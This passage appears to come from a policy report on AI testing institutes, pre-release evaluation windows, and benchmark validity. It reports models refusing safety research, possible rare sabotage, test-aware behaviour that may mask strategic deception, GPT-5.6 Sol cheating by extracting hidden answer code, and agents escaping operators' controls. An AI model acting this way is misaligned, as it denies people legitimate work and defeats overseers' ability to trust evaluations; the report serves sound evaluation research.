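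CAISI's leadership has been no more secure. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only days after he took charge, and some officials believed the administration's feud with Anthropic was the cause. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

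The centre also has a new name, its third, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order now directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the assessments are unpublished, so outsiders would struggle to find any.

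The government also has interests of its own. It doesn't sell models, but it buys them and wants the American industry to win. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA decides whether a model is unusually good at hacking, and it might also want to use such a model. This conflict of interest differs from a developer's and could bias the threshold for that decision in either direction. An agency has a reason to set it low if it wants early access to powerful models, while an administration that wants fast releases has a reason to set it high.

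OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its policy chief praised the centre's technical sophistication. The realistic alternative was the NSA, a security agency that might delay releases and explain less. A developer could reasonably prefer CAISI for that reason alone, so OpenAI's support doesn't necessarily mean that CAISI's testers are too lenient, as critics might conclude.

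The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. As a partial remedy, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. But they do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal would probably catch more technical errors, but it would do less to protect unwelcome findings from political pressure.

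UK AISI has a similar weakness in principle, because it is part of a government department and ministers could tell it to stop publishing. The American case matters for Britain because the White House closed off a legally unprotected source of public information in only a few days.

### What legal powers change

The European Union does not have to rely on developers' consent to test their models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 92 allows an evaluation when a provider's documents don't settle whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can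 appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it for ignoring the request.

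These powers close the gap that worries the Congressional Research Service, because a developer that sells in Europe can't simply decline an evaluation. But the Act doesn't make a developer wait for the Commission's approval before a release, and the Commission evaluates compliance only after requests for information have fallen short. In many cases the model will already have been public for weeks or months. UK AISI has no such powers, but it can get access to a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

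Compulsion may also change what evaluators learn. UK AISI wanted frank discussions with a company's own testers about how to get the best performance from a model. An engineer has less reason to volunteer a way of making the model more dangerous if a regulator can use the answer to justify a fine. The Commission can require access and documents, but it is much harder to make engineers helpful. However, the Commission doesn't have to consider, as a voluntary institute does, whether it will lose access to the next model after a harsh report. The European approach is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule or investigating a suspected breach, and the British one to finding problems while a developer can still fix them quietly.

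Legal powers don't remove politics either, because the Commission, which decides when to open an evaluation and whether to impose a fine, is a political body. But a law at least sets out who may demand what and on which grounds, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The American framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether officials follow it.

### Urgent tests and slow measurement

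Institutes also have to divide their own time. In an early post, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. The first used automated tests and took one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If these tests found something worrying, staff moved to a second tier with more manual work, which took another one or two weeks. The third, with full red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, could take several more weeks. An institute that needed all three could easily still be testing when a 30-day period ended.

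UK AISI saved time during testing by preparing before its staff received a model. They designed the tests, had them reviewed and outlined the report, including the kinds of claims it might make. This is a version of preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see the data, and it makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

UK AISI's staff called it an open question whether a harmless result in the first tier means that the third would also have found nothing. Urgent testing can't answer this, because the institute would have to run the resource-intensive third-tier tests on models that looked safe in the first tier, and a team short of time skips those models. Every release could go smoothly without the institute learning how often its first tier misses a danger.

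Urgent work can quickly use up an institute's capacity. CAISI, for example, had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or at least one every three weeks even if it began testing in January 2024. Some of these may have been small, but a centre working at that rate has little room for studies that aren't tied to a particular release.

Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a dangerous task, are slow partly because they need many participants. Suppose 20% of beginners can complete a harmless stand-in for the task using internet search, and 35% can with a model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 135 people in each group, or 270 in all. They would also have to show that success at the stand-in task predicts success at the dangerous one.

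The government is still working on such methods. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide from the renamed centre ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The comment period lasts 90 days, three times the longest access period in the June order. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre has also worked with the NSA and CISA on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. So the halt seems to apply to assessments of particular models, not to everything the centre writes. Guidance on methods may have continued because it doesn't embarrass any company or reveal what the government knows about a model.

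NIST's testbed is another piece of slow measurement work. The agency launched it in July 2026 with data withheld from developers, so it can reuse the same questions for years to see whether models are really improving, which is difficult with a public benchmark. Collecting the data and checking the answers takes time, but this work does not have to fit a release date. It suits NIST, CAISI's parent agency, because NIST can keep a measurement programme going while CAISI's evaluators deal with the next launch.

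Keeping test questions secret is difficult, however. If NIST sends them to a model on a developer's servers, the developer could log them, so NIST needs either a promise that the company won't or a copy of the model on government machines. Scores also reveal a little information about the questions. A company that could submit 50 versions of a model and release the one with the best score would be selecting partly for luck on those particular questions. NIST can reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts or reporting only rough scores.

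Keeping test questions secret also makes faulty ones harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers found the broken coding tasks by reading them, and nobody outside NIST can do the same for questions it never releases. If the answer key were wrong for a quarter of the questions, a very capable model might appear to have stopped improving at 75%, and its developer would have no evidence to support a complaint. NIST could help outsiders check for such errors by retiring and publishing a random sample of questions each year. With 200 published questions, they could estimate the share of faulty ones in the whole set to within about six percentage points, while the rest stayed secret.

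## What can be learned in the short time before a release?

UK AISI described its quickest tier of testing as taking one to two weeks, and developers have often given outsiders less time. The institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, according to Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic released the model the following week (Fortune, 2025). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week.

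Outside testers had little more time with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. UK AISI tested it for three working days, according to Anthropic's system card. Apollo received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. The model was public by 9 February, when Anthropic published *Behind the model launch* (2026), which describes a small group of customers who also get each new model only days before everyone else.

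The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to test its models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says that GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but it was describing its own red teaming and automated tests, so outside testers may not have had more time.

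Charnock and colleagues sort these windows into bands, including no access before release, less than a week, and more than 20 business days. The 20-day threshold comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of that time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The longest period in the US order is 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so it is about equal to the Code's minimum for most evaluations.

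### What a few days are enough for

Within a few days, an evaluator with a finished test can run it on a new model, compare the results with those of older models and read some of the transcripts. UK AISI did this with Opus 4.6, testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside a company, and found no instances. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, against about 60% for the two Claude models used for comparison. Staff learned from the transcripts that the new model often completed the technical work while saying it disapproved of the research.

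The refusals show how short tests of successive models can build on each other. UK AISI had already told Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused some of its research requests. No Anthropic employee had reported that such refusals hindered their own work, but the company was able to reproduce them. It then built its own test, on which the refusal rate fell from around 60% for the earlier models to 14% for Opus 4.6. UK AISI needed only enough time to notice the fault, because Anthropic could investigate it between releases.

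A few days of testing give much weaker evidence that a behaviour never happens than that it can happen. If a model sabotages none of 1,000 simulated projects, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a million similar projects would include about 3,000 cases of sabotage. UK AISI warned that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. More trials would lower the upper limit for rare behaviour, but they would not detect a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

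### What a week leaves out

Apollo ran into this problem with two successive models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used strategic deception in Apollo's tests, while comparison models did so in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. However, Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5 was honest partly because it had noticed the test.

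To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how artificial a scenario looks, check that the realistic versions fool the particular model being tested, and see whether deception increases as suspicion falls. Apollo had no time for this with Sonnet 4.5 and published preliminary findings with a caveat. Opus 4.6 also often said it was being tested, and this time Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. This statement is more useful to readers than a reassurance based on doubtful tests, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

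Apollo could probably have prepared some of those experiments in the four months between the two models, but a disguise for a test that works on one model may fail on the next. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 a real conversation and a simulated one, the model identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Evaluators would therefore have to recheck their disguises on each new model, which would take up days of the time before release.

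Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or rerun failed tests. Only some of this work requires the new model, though, and collecting human baselines, which are records of how people perform on the same tasks, doesn't require it at all. UK AISI estimates how long its hacking tasks take an expert, but it has timed people on only a little over a third of them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks, which each take eight hours or more. Timing ten experts on each of those six would take at least 480 hours of skilled work. An institute can do this at any time of year, so it would be a poor use of a three-day window before a release.

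Replicating an evaluation requires the model, a second team and usually a second testing period. Before release, the second team may get a different checkpoint. If its results differ from the first team's, nobody can be sure whether the model or the method caused the difference.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what a small number of runs can establish. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. UK AISI concludes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by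 itself once it has a foothold in them. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute did not make the same claim about well-defended systems.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, and one would have been enough. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible success rates that works reasonably well for small samples, runs from about 11% to 60%.

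In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished six of ten attempts. That is twice the earlier checkpoint's success rate, but the interval for the newer version is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps a great deal with the earlier one. By Fisher's exact test, if both versions really succeeded equally often, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. With only ten attempts each, the test would find a significant difference (p below 0.05) only about one time in eight, even if the true rates were 30% and 60%.

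To have an 80% chance of finding it, the number of attempts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

where 0.45 is the average of the two rates. A correction that brings the formula closer to Fisher's test raises this to 49. If the true rates were 40% and 50%, the uncorrected formula would give nearly 390 attempts for each version.

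The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the evidence comes partly from UK AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint finished that network in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version never finished it. If the earlier version also made ten attempts, the two networks together would give a p-value of about 0.07, much stronger evidence than either gives alone. Epoch AI also describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one. When evaluators have few runs, a second kind of test can be more useful than extra attempts at the first, because it also shows whether the improvement extends beyond one network.

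Extra attempts don't necessarily take extra days, because they can run at the same time. Each of UK AISI's attempts could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The 20 attempts on "The Last Ones" therefore had a combined limit of two billion tokens, and making 49 attempts for each of the two versions would raise it to 9.8 billion. An evaluator with that token limit and a generous query limit could finish within a few days. Developers could therefore improve some pre-release tests considerably without delaying a launch.

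An evaluator with a fixed budget, however, has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. Five attempts at 200 million tokens might be more informative for a release decision than ten at 100 million, since a developer mainly needs to know what a determined attacker could achieve. Ten shorter attempts would usually be better for comparing two versions.

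### A score that more days would not settle

METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. But METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software. On one software task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

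| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

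Each scoring rule has a plausible defence. Counting an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure makes sense because the model hasn't completed the task, but if it could have solved the task honestly, the low score partly measures its willingness to cheat. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, though someone worried about hacking might consider the exploit itself impressive. Discarding the attempts sounds neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. As a result, the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

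More runs of the same tasks would narrow the interval around each estimate without showing which estimate to use. METR lacks a scoring rule that evidence supports and other researchers accept. Researchers could close the loopholes, rerun the tasks and count how many the model can solve honestly among those it had cheated on. They could also vary the instructions, because METR believes that prompts and exact wording affect how often models cheat. They would then have to rescore older models the same way to compare the new figure with the earlier trend. Extra days before GPT-5.6's launch would have helped with some of the reruns, but not with agreeing on a rule and applying it to years of results.

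METR still reached a conclusion that OpenAI could use. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to inform a decision, but the judgement depended heavily on the developer's own figures.

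The same report raises another question that a longer window would not answer. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't tell which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

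### The case against longer windows

Longer testing windows burden developers by delaying releases and requiring staff time to oversee outside evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues. The staff who could help are probably often the same people who run the company's own tests, and they are already stretched. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argued that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing procedures. Delays can also harm the public. UK AISI expects advanced models to help defenders as well as attackers, so if a release is held back a month for tests, defenders can't use the model during that time to find faults they could repair.

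Developers also keep changing the model. Anthropic's early customers shape the version it ships, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the released version. A company could freeze the model for a month, but it would have to delay improvements, including safety fixes.

Evaluators can get more time by starting on early checkpoints of a model. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of such checkpoints since GPT-4. Evaluators can then find the tasks that break and adapt their tools while the developer is still working on the model. But people may assume that results for an early checkpoint also apply to the final model. According to Epoch AI, this happened with Mythos Preview. Some commentators thought it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early version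 but not of the one that Anthropic gave to its partners.

Evaluators could reduce this confusion by repeating a small part of their tests on the final version. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant differences between the shared snapshots and the released model on the behaviours it and the outsiders had studied. But a small repeat can detect only large changes. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" before a change and ten after would usually fail to detect a doubling of the success rate, so the final check should include quick tests that can be run hundreds of times.

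Testing can also continue after release. On 3 March 2026, about a month after Opus 4.6 became public, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that the model would sabotage work, which led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after deployment because a one-time check goes out of date as the system changes, and because incidents and real use provide new evidence. If a late test finds something dangerous in a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Even with a hosted model, some harm may occur in the weeks before the result, so later testing is a poor substitute for testing before release where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

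A staged release allows more testing before the public has access. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in a limited preview, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. The developer gets early feedback and perhaps some revenue while evaluators keep working. This helps evaluators only if the developer is still willing to postpone the general release when they find a problem.

Deeper access can make up for some missing time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can get more precise results from fewer samples if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. This should help more with short answers than with a 32-step attack. They also suggest that richer information about a model can partly offset a short testing period, but warn that evaluators with very little time can't review much of it. A team with three days may therefore find a short summary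 of the developer's own tests more useful than hundreds of pages of internal reports.

Evaluators have limited time as well. If four developers each released a major model every two months, there would be 24 releases a year. Spending four weeks on each would take 96 weeks, or nearly a full year's work for two teams, for a single kind of test. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators deeper access for a large jump in capability than for a minor update. Time could be allocated the same way, provided that evaluators get at least a few days with every model, because the second checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows that capabilities can improve a lot without a new model name.

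## What does research on evaluation validity need, and what holds academics back?

Research into whether a test is valid can usually wait until a model is public, so the lack of early access hinders academics less here than in pre-release testing. Some questions about validity require only the test itself and a few careful readers, while others require a laboratory, more than a hundred volunteers and most of a year.

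### Do the questions cover the ability?

A benchmark's questions are a small sample of all those its builders could have asked. To check how well they cover an ability, researchers define the ability, list its parts and compare the questions with the list. They need every question, the scoring rule and people who know the subject, but no access to a model. A small team could probably check one benchmark in a few weeks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

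The same team, led from Oxford, reviewed how academics build benchmarks in general. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and human experts chose the final 445, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

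Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested. At least 27% included some questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

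These figures describe what authors reported. A benchmark can rank models correctly even if its authors skipped the statistics, and the review didn't rerun any tests to check. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524 on 46 papers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore approximate, but 16.0% is so low that a few disagreements would hardly change the conclusion.

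Bean and colleagues could do all this with published papers. They left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and they could not include the private tests of models' biological and hacking abilities that inform release decisions.

### Does the result survive a change of method?

Another way to check a test is to rephrase the prompts, change the answer format or use a different scoring rule, then run it again. If the ranking of the models changes, the original scores depended partly on the method. Researchers need the questions, ordinary access to several models, and enough money for the repeated runs. The models also have to stay the same until the last run is finished.

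Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each, for a total of at most about three million answers. Their approach comes from a 1959 psychology paper by Campbell and Fiske. Two tests of the same trait should agree even if they use different methods, and they should agree more with each other than with tests of other traits. AI benchmarks agree when they rank the models in a similar order.

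For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format often predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared subject. When the researchers classified formats only by whether another AI model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. So a reasoning test and a refusal test may rank models alike partly because an AI grades both.

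One popular benchmark, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then have to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resemble their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a developer could improve its reported result on bias just by training a model that reasons better.

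Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, but they can't say why. The disagreement may be a sign of poor measurement, or may only mean that a label such as "bias" covers several unrelated things. Some of the agreement between benchmarks could also come from a general ability that helps with every test, which the analysis doesn't control for. Because the team used only public tests with single-turn questions and automatic scoring, its results don't apply directly to a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

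### Have the models seen the answers?

Outsiders who can't see a developer's training data have to judge from a model's answers whether it was trained on the test questions. They can ask it to complete a question from memory, as OpenAI did when it audited SWE-bench Verified, or write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Writing new questions takes a few weeks and testing models on them needs only ordinary access, but someone must check that the new questions aren't harder. According to Bean and colleagues, models did significantly worse on new questions that resembled GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, so some of their earlier success probably came from memorization.

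A model can also gain from practising on similar questions, without having seen the exact ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

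P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

In Singh and colleagues' data, 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January, so memorising old prompts could help a model even though users are supposed to keep bringing new ones. They then trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons against a rival model, while the version with 70% won 49.9%. The 70% version did slightly worse than the version with none on a general-knowledge benchmark.

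LMArena, which runs the site, disputes what this means. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, while people vote on the site. ArenaHard's rankings follow the site's closely, so Arena data would probably help with human voters too, but we can't tell how much from the experiment.

### What outsiders could establish about Chatbot Arena

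The same researchers found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the Arena and published only one score. They collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company made them. By this count, Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Even if all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean. To see the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

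LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap should not be taken as a real difference. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a company that is allowed to pick its best score benefits from this noise. LMArena estimates that selection adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This fits the calculation above. The best of 50 draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about five, which more votes would explain.

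The researchers' simulation of larger gains is less convincing. LMArena objects that the size of the gains depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena's first reactions disappointed Simon Willison, a software developer, because they didn't address the point he found most interesting, that a company can quietly discard all its lower scores. LMArena thinks helping companies find their best model is good, and says any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for. But it promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

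Outsiders could therefore show that private testing happened and that it can inflate a score, but not how much Meta gained, because they never saw the scores of its private versions. They may also have credited some models to the wrong company, since they relied on the models' own responses to identify their developers. LMArena has the records that would settle both points. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on the risks of private evaluations, counts Chatbot Arena among them because part of its process is hidden, even though anyone can vote.

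Part of the evidence was not public either. The first author and seven colleagues worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the repeated prompts came from data that Cohere received as a participant. Their five co-authors at universities and a non-profit institute could not have obtained this data on their own. Competing on the leaderboard also gave Cohere a commercial reason to complain about larger rivals.

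### Does a good score predict anything outside the test?

To check whether a test predicts real outcomes, researchers have to measure those outcomes separately. For a biology benchmark, that means an uplift study in a real laboratory, which needs volunteers, equipment, ethical approval and months of work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Most of the team worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one of the two senior authors was at METR. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working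 alone and with harmless materials on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without (6.6%). So few people finished that the effect of AI is very uncertain. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

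The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, based on pilot simulations. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need about 435 people in each group, or almost six times as many people overall as the original trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

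Other results suggest AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

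The benchmarks had suggested that the models would help much more, since leading models were already outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory methods. Yet the participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can spot a wrong answer, while beginners often can't do either. The participants also had only four hours of training and may not have used the models well; 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph. If the second explanation is right, people with more practice could get much more help from the same models.

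The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, while the trial had begun with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The trial doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 would help a beginner, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst case. But the success rate without AI doesn't depend on the model, so it gives a later trial a much better basis for choosing its sample size. Later trials could also reuse the step-by-step measure of progress.

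### Costs and disappearing models

Some validity research is cheap. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips. At a hypothetical $4 an hour, that would cost about $4,200, not counting staff time and fees for closed models. They also published the models' answers, so a researcher with a new benchmark can run it on a few of the same models and compare the rankings.

Tests of agents cost far more, because each attempt can use millions of tokens. Comparing two versions of a model properly on UK AISI's simulated company network could take 9.8 billion tokens, which would cost $49,000 at a hypothetical average of $5 per million. Epoch AI reportedly used over $220,000 of compute in September 2026 when it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt Erdős problems, a collection of mathematics questions. That wasn't a validity study, but repeating it with different prompts could cost a similar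 amount, which would use up most of a £200,000 grant, the largest that UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered.

Studies with people can cost even more. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, roughly 22,600 hours in total. Paying them a hypothetical $20 an hour would cost about $450,000, not including laboratory equipment. Few university groups could pay for this out of an ordinary grant.

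Money won't help a team repeat a study a year later if the developer has retired the model version it used. The team then faces the same problem as evaluators who get different checkpoints before a release. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely, but they depend on the developer for access to a closed one.

Models disappear from leaderboards too. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry method can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were matched against the same other models, but it assumes that conditions stay the same. On Chatbot Arena, English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, so a retired model keeps a score based on an older mix of questions. In a simulation by Singh and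 colleagues, removing one of four models halfway through such a shift changed the order of the other three. LMArena has promised to mark clearly which models it has retired.

The models in use can change even during an eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. This made the trial more realistic, since people do switch to newer models, but the AI group's results can't be attributed to any one model.

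### Usage terms and the safe-harbour proposal of 2024

To test whether a safeguard works, a researcher has to try to break it, which companies' usage terms are meant to prevent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that leading companies' terms prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended the accounts of some researchers acting in good faith, without warning or a chance to appeal. A suspended researcher also loses access for all their other projects, so some people chose safer subjects or shared their findings only with close colleagues.

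"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little to help someone after an automatic filter has closed their account.

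One objection is that people with bad intentions could call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, or that companies could at least give reasons for a suspension and hear appeals. The first option also means that the company being tested doesn't choose the researchers. Longpre and colleagues thought existing access programmes tended to favour people with connections to the company.

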